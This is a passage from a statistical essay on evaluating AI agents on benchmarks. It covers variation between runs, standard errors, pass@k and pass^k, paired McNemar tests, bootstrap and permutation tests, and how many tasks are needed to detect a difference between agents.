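| Agent and tasks | Tasks × runs | Score | ICC | Most that reruns can cut the standard error |
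|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 3 | 26 × 64 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 45% |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 50 × 64 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 30% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 3 | 26 × 64 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 21% |
| GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 50 × 64 | 63.5% | 0.74 | 14% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 1 | 53 × 64 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 50 × 5 | 87.2% | 0.93 | 4% |

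*AgentLens* (2026) found the opposite pattern with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary between runs. Over five runs at 32 test points in a programming benchmark, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. An agent varies most on tasks near the limit of its ability, so the ICC depends on both the agent and the benchmark, and a value measured for one pair can't be applied to another.

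Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, but their own results show that this rule is too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o with search, although its ICC was lower (0.50 versus 0.74). With 64 runs per question, run-to-run variation shifts each score by about one point either way, so the gain on those 50 questions is real. Judging whether it extends to other questions requires the standard error of the difference, which the ICC alone does not give.

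Estimates of the ICC from a few runs also tend to be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated B from the variance of the questions' average scores, which includes W/r from random variation between runs. This hardly matters with 64 runs, but with two runs the ICC for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level came out at 0.43 instead of 0.30. Subtracting W/r from the variance of the averages corrects this.

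Even 64 runs per question left 95% intervals of ±8 to ±12 points on FRAMES, because there were only 50 questions. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) show the same limit with current models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks with partial credit. For each score, they calculated an interval that allows for the choice of tasks (±3.3 to ±5.5 points) and one that allows only for reruns (±0.4 to ±1.9). The paper describes the first kind as two to ten times wider.

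The top of that range is due largely to one model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose rerun interval was only ±0.4. For the other six models, the ratio was between two and four. Fable's interval was probably so narrow because its five full-run scores happened to land close together, which is the weakness in full-run estimates that Wang describes. Its scores on the same task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, which implies a rerun interval of at least ±1.5 if runs on different tasks are independent. Even a ratio of two to four means that most of the uncertainty came from the tasks.

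Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of model and scaffold 52 times. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. A team can use their data to estimate how reliably an agent does that one task, but with n = 1 the data contain no information about B, and more runs would not add any.

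Reruns are more useful when only performance on the fixed set of tasks matters, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. They are also more useful for comparing two similar agents on the same tasks, because much of the variance between tasks cancels out. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks was only about a sixth of that from variation between runs.

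### Counting runs as if they were tasks

An evaluator with 250 results from 50 tasks might put n = 250 into the binomial formula. For the agent with a score of 60% and an ICC of 0.6, this gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The correct standard error for generalized accuracy is 5.7 points, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 71% of the time. For benchmark accuracy, 3.1 points is too large, and the correct figure is 2.0.

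The formula fails because runs of the same task tend to agree. If an agent has solved a task four times, a fifth success is hardly news. The variance for generalized accuracy is larger than the formula assumes by a factor of

1 + (r − 1) · ICC,

which is 3.4 in this example. The 250 runs are therefore worth about as much as 74 runs at 74 different tasks.

The paper by Mustahsan and colleagues gives a general formula for the standard error that wrongly divides by the number of questions times the number of runs. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, that formula would give an interval of about ±1.5 points. The paper's results tables correctly use the spread of the 50 question averages, which gives ±8.5 points.

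To calculate the standard error correctly, the evaluator first averages each task's runs, so a task solved in four of five runs counts as 0.8. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 task averages divided by √50. The 95% interval extends 2.01 standard errors on each side of the mean, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because there are only 50 tasks.

### Tasks from the same project or app

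Results on different tasks can be correlated, just as results from repeated runs can. All of SWE-bench's tasks come from twelve Python projects, and an agent that handles Django's code well is likely to do well on many of the Django tasks. If 50 tasks come from ten projects, five from each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The standard error for a 60% score then rises from 6.9 to 9.3 points.

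Clustered standard errors handle groups of any size without requiring a known correlation. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from each task's result, adds up these deviations within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)² ).

If results within a group are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the results tend to succeed or fail together, the deviations add up and the clustered standard error is larger. Miller compared the two using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a test that asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as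 large on a second reading test.

With twelve projects, the method has only twelve group totals, so its intervals are prone to the undercoverage that Bowyer and colleagues found on small sets. The right grouping also depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how an agent will do on an unfamiliar project should group tasks by project, but someone interested only in those twelve projects can treat them as fixed.

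D'Oro and colleagues treated groups as fixed in their phone-app benchmark. Their hierarchical bootstrap works through the levels of tasks, configurations and runs in order:

1. Within each app, draw tasks at random until there are as many as in the original set. A task can be drawn more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, redraw its configurations in the same way.
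3. For each drawn configuration, redraw its runs.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the 15 apps.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks with 15 apps, eight tasks per app, 27 configurations per task and three runs per configuration. When they redrew only the runs, the 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing tasks too raised it to 95%. Tasks mattered so much because their success rates varied widely within each app, with a standard deviation of about 25 points in the simulation, which was modeled on the real results.

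The exact match to 95% depends partly on how that simulation was set up. In another, with much smaller differences between tasks, the full method's intervals contained the true score every time, so they were wider than necessary. Each task's score already includes random variation from its runs, so redrawing the runs as well as the tasks counts some of that variation twice. A simpler version redraws only the tasks and keeps all of each task's runs together, as *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) does with 931 runs across 289 tasks. Neither version accounts for uncertainty from the choice of apps. The intervals from D'Oro and colleagues describe performance on their 15 apps, and an agent could do much worse on other apps.

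Scaffolds add another level if the aim is to rank models rather than complete agents. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from HAL, where each benchmark uses only two or three scaffolds. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, even unlimited similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097. HAL rarely repeats runs, so they could not separate run-to-run luck from interactions between particular models, scaffolds and tasks.

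### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Repeated runs also make it possible to report more than an average. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

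with C as in the binomial formula. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary score.

The two measures separate agents with the same average. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. The other has an even chance on every task, so its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. Real agents differ in the same way:

| Agent and tasks | Score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
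|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

A high pass@k can hide a low chance of success on any one attempt. A task that an agent solves 10% of the time has a pass@k of 41% at k = 5 and 65% at k = 10. Pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is reasonable to expect if a programmer has good tests but much less so if the tests exist only in the benchmark's grader. D'Oro and colleagues object to pass@k for agents that operate apps, because a failed attempt may already have sent a payment or deleted a message.

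They also prove that if each task in a benchmark starts from the same state and responds in the same way each time, pass@k equals the expected score of a script that replays recorded runs without looking at the screen. For each task, the script replays one successful run from the model's k attempts, if there is one. On OSWorld, such a script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model whose runs it copied.

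By contrast, pass^k hides progress on tasks that an agent can't yet solve reliably. At k = 5, an agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time gains only 3 points on that task. A 90% success rate counts as 59%, which may be appropriate when an agent handles customers' money but is harsh when it drafts code that a programmer will review.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Even with five runs per task, these counts depend partly on which tasks were chosen. The exact 95% intervals for 15 and 9 out of 100 are 9% to 24% and 4% to 16%, so GPT-6 Astra's apparent advantage in consistency might not hold on another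 100 tasks.

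## When can two agents tested on the same tasks be told apart?

Comparing two agents task by task can reveal a difference even when the intervals for their scores overlap, which many readers would call a tie. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% (95% interval 42.8% to 50.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% (35.7% to 44.3%). When Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the two models task by task, the interval for the difference was 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero.

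Checking whether two agents' 95% confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to tell the agents apart, partly because it is too strict. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference between independent scores is only √2 times that of a single score, so a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. Intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

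The other reason is that both agents attempted the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to have many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap between them barely changes. Each agent's separate interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but most of that uncertainty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Only the disagreements count

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared 34 of HAL's runs on 48 of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini. The best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. Does that gap show that the more expensive agent is better?

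Suppose that the expensive agent, A, solved 33 tasks and the cheap one, B, solved 26. Many patterns of results would give those totals. Here is one:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| A fails | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 48 |

A's lead comes entirely from the 11 discordant tasks, which only one agent solves. The 24 tasks that both agents solve add equally to both scores, and the 13 that neither solves add nothing. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, A's lead is b − c, here 9 − 2 = 7.

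Agents with identical scores can still solve different tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 and neither solved 86. The remaining 36 tasks were discordant, with each entry solving 18 that the other did not.

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss. If both agents have the same chance pᵢ of solving each task i, the chance that A solves it and B fails is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and so is the chance that B solves it and A fails. So when only one agent solved a task, it is equally likely to have been A or B. *Instability Floors* (2026), which applies the test to fairness audits of clinical agents, notes that the test needs only one run per agent and doesn't require knowing pᵢ.

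With m = b + c discordant tasks, the p-value is the chance that m fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the tasks did:

p = 2 · [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ,

where k is the smaller of b and c. If b equals c, the p-value is 1. For a split of 9 to 2, the sum is 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, and 2 × 67/2,048 is 0.065. The same seven-task lead gives p = 0.016 if the split is 7 to 0, and p = 0.12 if it is 11 to 4. Neither the scores nor the size of the lead settles whether A is better, because 33 and 26 successes are compatible with anything from 7 to 37 discordant tasks. A leaderboard that publishes only totals leaves its readers unable to run the test.

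Srinivasan and Menzies could not tell the two agents apart despite the 14.6-point gap, after correcting for the hundreds of pairs they tested. If the expensive agent had solved every task the cheap one solved, plus seven more, the difference would have remained statistically significant after the correction. The cheap agent must therefore have solved at least one task that the expensive one failed.

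The p-value mainly concerns generalized accuracy, because two perfectly repeatable agents would produce the same seven-task lead in every rerun of these 48 tasks, however their disagreements were split. If tasks are drawn at random, the coin-toss argument holds even when the agents have different strengths, because equal generalized accuracy makes "A only" and "B only" equally likely on the next task. For a claim about these 48 tasks alone, the test tends to be too cautious when the agents have different strengths, because some of the disagreements are not due to luck.

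Opposite strengths can also cancel out. If A is much better at database code and B at plotting code, each might solve 12 tasks that the other fails. This gives p = 1, although the agents are far from interchangeable.

### Why six tasks are the minimum

With one run per task, an exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant tasks (tasks that only one of the two agents solves) to reach p < 0.05. If all m discordant tasks favour the same agent, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.0625 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. The smallest observed gap that can be significant on n tasks is therefore 6/n, as Srinivasan and Menzies show. That is 12.5 percentage points on 48 tasks and 18.2 on 33.

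The 32 runs that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed on AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, span only 15.2 points from worst to best. This is below the floor, so no two of them could differ significantly, even without a correction for testing many pairs.

Each agent usually solves some tasks that the other fails, which increases the lead needed to tell them apart. If B alone solves one task, A alone must solve at least eight, for a lead of seven. A needs ten if B alone solves two, and fifteen if B alone solves five. In the last case, A's lead is ten tasks, or 20.8 percentage points on a 48-task benchmark.

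The floor applies to the observed gap. The true difference that a benchmark can reliably detect is larger and requires a separate calculation, which depends on how often the agents disagree as well as how far apart they are. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains this dependence for clinical trials.

### How much does pairing gain?

If A and B had each attempted a different random set of 48 tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores would be

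[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n.

For scores of 33 and 26 out of 48, the standard error is 9.8 points, and the 14.6-point gap has a p-value of 0.14. When both agents attempt the same tasks, the variance is smaller by twice the covariance of their results, divided by n. Wang writes this paired variance in terms of the discordant tasks alone:

[q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²] / n,

where q_A = b/n is the share of tasks that only A solves and q_B = c/n is the share that only B solves. The table applies the formula to four splits with the same totals.

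| Split | Correlation between results | Standard error of the difference | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 0.73 | 5.1 points | 0.016 |
| 9 to 2 | 0.55 | 6.6 points | 0.065 |
| 11 to 4 | 0.37 | 7.8 points | 0.12 |
| 15 to 8 | 0.01 | 9.8 points | 0.21 |

In the first row, pairing cuts the standard error nearly in half. Achieving the same reduction without pairing would take almost four times as many tasks. Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error in the last row, because the agents' results are almost unrelated.

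The correlation between results depends on how repeatable the agents are and on whether they find the same tasks hard. If r is the correlation between the two agents' true chances of success across tasks, the correlation between the results of single runs is

r · √(ICC_A · ICC_B).

If two agents each have an ICC of 0.6 and have identical strengths, their results have a correlation of 0.6. Pairing helps little if either agent's results vary a lot from run to run, or if the agents are good at different tasks.

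Wang found that for most pairs of models with similar scores, the paired variance is close to the variance of one model's score, or about half the unpaired variance. When task-level results are missing, the standard error of the difference can therefore be estimated as roughly that of a single score, which is about 7 points at 60% on 48 tasks. Wang also found exceptions, so this estimate can help interpret a published gap but can't replace the test.

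Pairing results by task reduces the standard error more than usual for the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified. Their outcomes differ on 36 of the 500 tasks, which gives a paired standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 2.6 for independent samples. Pairing helps less for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because Vrdoljak and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between their task scores. It narrowed the interval for their 3.6-point difference from about ±7.2 points to ±5.5, which still includes zero.

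Miller gives a formula for combining published standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation).

He recommends that developers publish the correlation along with the scores. His worked example slightly understates the benefit of pairing because of an arithmetic error. With equal variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, but the example gives 1/9.

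Evaluators sometimes give up this gain unnecessarily. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design neutron instruments, uses an unpaired test to compare two set-ups that ran the same tasks, on the grounds that the runs were separate episodes. Runs by different agents are always separate episodes, but they still form pairs because they share a task, and the coin-toss argument depends only on that.

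### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be. The simplest confidence interval for the difference is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. For the 9-to-2 split, this is 14.6 ± 12.9 points, or 1.7 to 27.5 points.

Like the Wald interval for a single score, this interval is too narrow when the counts are small, and it has zero width when there are no discordant tasks. A simple fix, similar to the Agresti-Coull interval, is to add one task to each of b and c, which adds two to n, and then apply the same formula.

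A third method starts with the share of discordant tasks that A wins, here 9 of 11. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) calculates the exact binomial interval for this share and converts it to an interval for the odds, b/c. For 9 of 11, the interval is 48% to 98% for the share and 0.9 to 43 for the odds. A share s corresponds to a difference in scores of (2s − 1) × m/n.

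| Split | Plain interval | With one task added to each side | From the exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 4.6 to 24.6 | 2.9 to 25.1 | 2.6 to 14.6 |
| 9 to 2 | 1.7 to 27.5 | 0.4 to 27.6 | −0.8 to 21.9 |
| 11 to 4 | −0.7 to 29.9 | −1.7 to 29.7 | −3.2 to 26.4 |

The interval from the exact share always agrees with the exact McNemar test about whether zero is plausible. But it treats the number of discordant tasks as fixed, so its upper limits are too low. With a 7-to-0 split, it could never extend beyond the observed 14.6 points. The adjusted interval better describes how large the difference might be. For the 9-to-2 split, it barely excludes zero while the exact test barely fails to reject, so an evaluator who reports both should expect questions about the discrepancy. In either case, A is probably better, by an amount that could be close to zero or more than 25 points.

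### Exact, mid-p or chi-square?

Quinn McNemar's original test of 1947 did not count coin tosses. It used the bell curve, with

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

or equivalently a chi-square statistic equal to z². For 9 to 2, z is 2.11 and the p-value is 0.035, compared with 0.065 for the exact test. An evaluator could report A's lead as significant or not by choosing between two standard versions of the same test.

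*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes two medical studies with few discordant patients, meaning patients whose two results differed. In one, doctors tested 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. In the other, doctors recorded complete responses in 161 cancer patients who received further treatment after a transplant. Only 22 of the 161 were discordant, which shows that even a large sample can have few discordant patients.

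| Data | Split | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 agent tasks | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 48 agent tasks | 9 to 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 48 agent tasks | 11 to 4 | 0.12 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| 21 children | 7 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 161 cancer patients | 16 to 6 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.033 |

The exact test is conservative for the same reason as the Clopper-Pearson interval. With 11 discordant tasks, a 9-to-2 split isn't significant at the 5% level. The next most uneven split, 10 to 1, has a p-value of 0.012, so the real chance of a false positive is 1.2% rather than 5%. Fagerland and colleagues calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rates and association between the paired results. For samples of 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.1%. That average somewhat exaggerates how conservative the test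 is, because many of the combinations had success rates near 0% or 100%, where there are few discordant pairs and hardly any test can reject the null hypothesis.

The mid-p test is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. When b and c differ, this means subtracting C(m, k)/2ᵐ from the two-sided exact p-value. In the same calculations, its false-positive rate averaged 3.7% for 35 to 60 pairs and did not exceed 5% in any of the 9,595 combinations. The chi-square test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of them, with a maximum of 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small and moderate samples.

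Agent researchers mostly use the exact test anyway. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it over chi-square for *CatchBench*, a benchmark of methods for catching agent failures, because the two tests gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 at their discordant counts. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, follows the common rule of using the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and, above that, a chi-square test with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c. Switching tests changes little, since Fagerland and colleagues found the corrected version at least as conservative as the exact test.

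The disagreement is about which numbers of discordant pairs the 5% error limit should cover. Fagerland and colleagues averaged the error over every number that might have occurred, including numbers too small for any test to reject. The exact test keeps the error below 5% for the number that did occur. The difference is clearest when there are few discordant pairs. Under the chi-square test, a 4-to-0 split is significant (p = 0.046), although four fair coins all land the same way 12.5% of the time. Under mid-p, a 5-to-0 split is significant (p = 0.031), although five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time. The floor of 6/n therefore falls to 4/n with the chi-square test and 5/n with mid-p.

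Mid-p is a good choice for routine comparisons because it detects more real differences and its average error rate stays within the stated level. For a claim that rests on a handful of tasks, the exact test's stronger guarantee is worth missing some real differences. It is more important to choose the test before seeing the results and to publish b and c, as *NeutronGym* does, so that readers can see how few tasks a difference rests on.

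### Several runs per task

With five runs of each agent on each task, most results are no longer simply "solved" or "failed", so a two-by-two table can't record them. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage their memory across sessions, has three runs per task and analyses them in three ways. The first applies McNemar's test to every pair of runs, which counts runs as if they were tasks. The second takes a majority vote within each task, which counts each task once but treats two successes out of three the same as three. The third keeps each task's average, which is the best starting point. For each task i, the evaluator subtracts B's average from A's to get a difference dᵢ, and analyses the n differences.

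The **paired bootstrap** repeatedly resamples the tasks with replacement, keeping both agents' results on each task together, and averages the differences between them. The middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval. For a two-sided p-value, the evaluator doubles the share of averages at or below zero or the share at or above zero, whichever is smaller.

The bootstrap assumes that the tasks are independent draws and that the sample is varied enough to represent the wider class. The second assumption fails badly when few tasks are discordant. With single runs and a 7-to-0 split, a resample can show no lead for A only if it misses all seven discordant tasks, so the bootstrap p-value is about 0.001, compared with 0.016 for the exact test. Even a 4-to-0 split gets a bootstrap p-value of 0.03. At 9 to 2 the bootstrap gives about 0.035, close to the chi-square result. Wang shows that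 the bootstrap and the coin-toss test agree, but his argument relies on the bell curve, which requires a reasonable number of discordant tasks. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which studies how email agents cope with reworded requests, uses the exact test for its single-run results because 20 of its 114 comparisons had fewer than 10 discordant items.

If tasks come in related groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares coding agents on 280 chains of tasks from 140 code repositories, using a bootstrap that resamples the repositories. It also reports the exact McNemar test. One pair of models differs significantly under the bootstrap but not under the exact test (p = 0.064). McNemar's test ignores the grouping, so neither result is automatically safer.

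The **sign-flip permutation test** extends the coin-toss argument to averages. If the agents are equally good on every task, swapping their labels on any task changes only the sign of dᵢ. The evaluator flips each sign at random, averages the differences, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With one pass-or-fail run per task, this is exactly the McNemar test. With several runs, more tasks have a nonzero difference, so the six-task minimum seldom matters.

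The test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero when the agents are equal, and approximate otherwise. Vrdoljak and colleagues used it with 20,000 sets of flips. For the 3.6-point lead of Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra, they reported a bootstrap interval of −1.4 to 9.7 points and a permutation p-value, corrected for several comparisons, of 0.20. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) also swap labels within tasks, but they divide each average difference by its standard error before comparing it, which suits comparisons among many agents at once.

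The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** ranks the nonzero differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that A won. Ranking limits the influence of a few huge differences, which is useful for measures such as running time. The test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. If they aren't, a significant result need not mean that the average score differs. With single pass-or-fail runs, all the nonzero differences have the same size, so ranking them adds nothing to McNemar's test. Zhao and colleagues use Wilcoxon's test for a score based on ranks and also report a sign test, which counts only how many cases each method wins.

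Counting wins can lead to a different conclusion than comparing averages. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lower on 32, with 4 ties. A sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.001. But Qwen's average score was only 1.0 point higher, with an interval of −2.2 to 3.5, because DeepSeek's wins were by larger margins. Leaderboards rank agents by average score, so the appropriate test for a ranking is one that compares averages, using sign flips or the bootstrap.

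## How many tasks are needed to detect a difference, or to rule one out?

A benchmark may have too few tasks to detect a difference between two agents. Evaluators can check this before running the agents, using the true difference they want to detect and the share of tasks on which the agents are likely to disagree.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose that agent A alone solves a share q_A of the wider class of tasks, and agent B alone solves a share q_B. The true difference is δ = q_A − q_B, and the discordant share is ψ = q_A + q_B. If each agent makes one run per task, the number of shared tasks needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

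n = (1.96 · √ψ + 0.84 · √(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Connor published this formula in 1987, and the manual page for *power pairedproportions* in the statistics program Stata gives worked examples. On each task, A's result minus B's is 1, −1 or 0. If the agents are equally good, this difference has variance ψ, which the term with 1.96 uses to set how large a lead must be to count as significant. If the true difference is δ, the variance is ψ − δ². The term with 0.84 raises the number of tasks so that 80% of repetitions would exceed that threshold. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. Because δ² is in the denominator, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks if the discordant share ψ stays the same.

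In the table, B alone always solves 5% of the tasks, and only A's share changes.

| True difference | A alone solves | Discordant share | Tasks needed | Expected discordant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25% | 30% | about 56 | 17 |
| 10 points | 15% | 20% | about 155 | 31 |
| 5 points | 10% | 15% | about 470 | 70 |
| 2 points | 7% | 12% | about 2,350 | 282 |

A benchmark of 50 tasks is nearly large enough to detect a 20-point difference but far too small to detect a 5-point one. Even the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are barely enough to detect a 5-point difference.

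The formula approximates the chi-square version of McNemar's test, and the exact version needs somewhat more tasks. For the first row, an exact calculation gives about 60 tasks instead of 56. Fagerland and colleagues averaged over 15 combinations of success rates and association, and needed 49 pairs to detect a 25-point difference with the exact test and 42 with chi-square. A 15-point difference needed 113 pairs with the exact test and 103 with chi-square.

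*The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, also includes a formula by Miettinen, which gives a slightly different answer for the first row, 52 tasks. According to SAS, Miettinen's formula tends to be more accurate but can underestimate the number needed, whereas Connor's slightly overestimates it. The differences between the formulas are small compared with the uncertainty about ψ.

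A difference between agents A and B is easiest to detect when B never solves a task that A fails, because every discordant task then counts for A. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, calculated the power of the exact test for this case. Detecting a 15-point difference takes 52 tasks, a 10-point difference 78, and a 5-point difference 157. Real agents usually each solve some tasks that the other fails, so detecting the same difference takes more tasks.

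A high baseline score can also make a statistically significant improvement impossible. Sethi studied software that decides whether to keep a language model's answer or replace it. On 60 arithmetic problems, the model's first answers were wrong only four times, so even a perfect method of replacing them could have won only four discordant problems, which gives p = 0.125. Similarly, if an agent already solves 45 of 50 tasks, its successor can win at most five that the old agent failed, but the exact test requires six. Before paying for the successor's runs, an evaluator can check for this limit by counting the current agent's failures.

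### How often will the agents disagree?

The discordant share is harder to guess than the difference, and it matters just as much. If the agents' expected scores are p_A and p_B, and their results are not negatively correlated, the share must satisfy

|p_A − p_B| ≤ ψ ≤ p_A + p_B − 2 · p_A · p_B.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which concerns trials that compare two medical tests, uses these limits to plan sample size. For agents, the discordant share is the proportion of tasks that exactly one of the two solves. It is at its lower limit when the better agent solves every task the other does, and at its upper limit when their results are unrelated. If the agents are expected to score 60% and 50%, the discordant share can range from 10% to 50%, and the required number of tasks from 76 to 390.

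With a fixed sample, power also depends on how strongly the paired outcomes are correlated. In a Stata example with 100 people whose votes change by about 10 points between elections, the power is 35% if the two votes have a correlation of 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, found that a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions. The first kind changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions.

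Published task-level results for similar agents are the easiest way to estimate ψ. A pilot also works, but a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. If two agents disagree on 10 of 50 pilot tasks, the exact 95% interval for ψ is 10% to 34%. Detecting a 10-point difference could then take from 76 to about 260 tasks.

With partial credit or several runs per task, the evaluator can use the variance of the task-by-task differences, s², in a simpler formula:

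n = 7.85 · s²/δ², or equivalently δ = 2.80 · s/√n.

The second version gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a benchmark of a given size would detect with 80% power. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used this method for a benchmark of 268 items with graded scores. A pilot with two models on 100 items gave a variance of 0.0457, so the full benchmark's minimum detectable difference is 3.7 points.

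Miller's figure of 1,000 questions for a new benchmark comes from the same formula. His example requires 969, but it repeats the arithmetic error in his paired variance, and the corrected figure is 727. Either number is far more than most agent benchmarks have the budget to run.

### What existing benchmarks can detect

Srinivasan and Menzies estimated minimum detectable differences for seven of HAL's benchmarks by simulation, using the patterns of disagreement in the real results.

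| Benchmark | Tasks analysed | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 6.6 points |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 12.2 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 13.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 20.7 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 22.8 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 24.9 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 30.2 points |

These figures are for a single comparison of two agents. Correcting for many comparisons would raise them.

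The minimum detectable difference is 30.2 points on the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline, compared with 20.7 points on the 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini. Most of the gap is probably due to agents disagreeing more often on the airline tasks. Under Connor's formula, the SWE-bench figure corresponds to a discordant share (the share of tasks that only one of the two agents solves) of about a quarter, and the airline figure to well over half. Two agents with unrelated results would disagree about as often as that, so pairing results by task gains almost nothing on the airline tasks.

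SciCode has the opposite problem. It is fairly sensitive for its size, with a minimum detectable difference of 12.2 points, but the agents' scores span only 9.2 points, so it can't reliably separate even the best agent from the worst.

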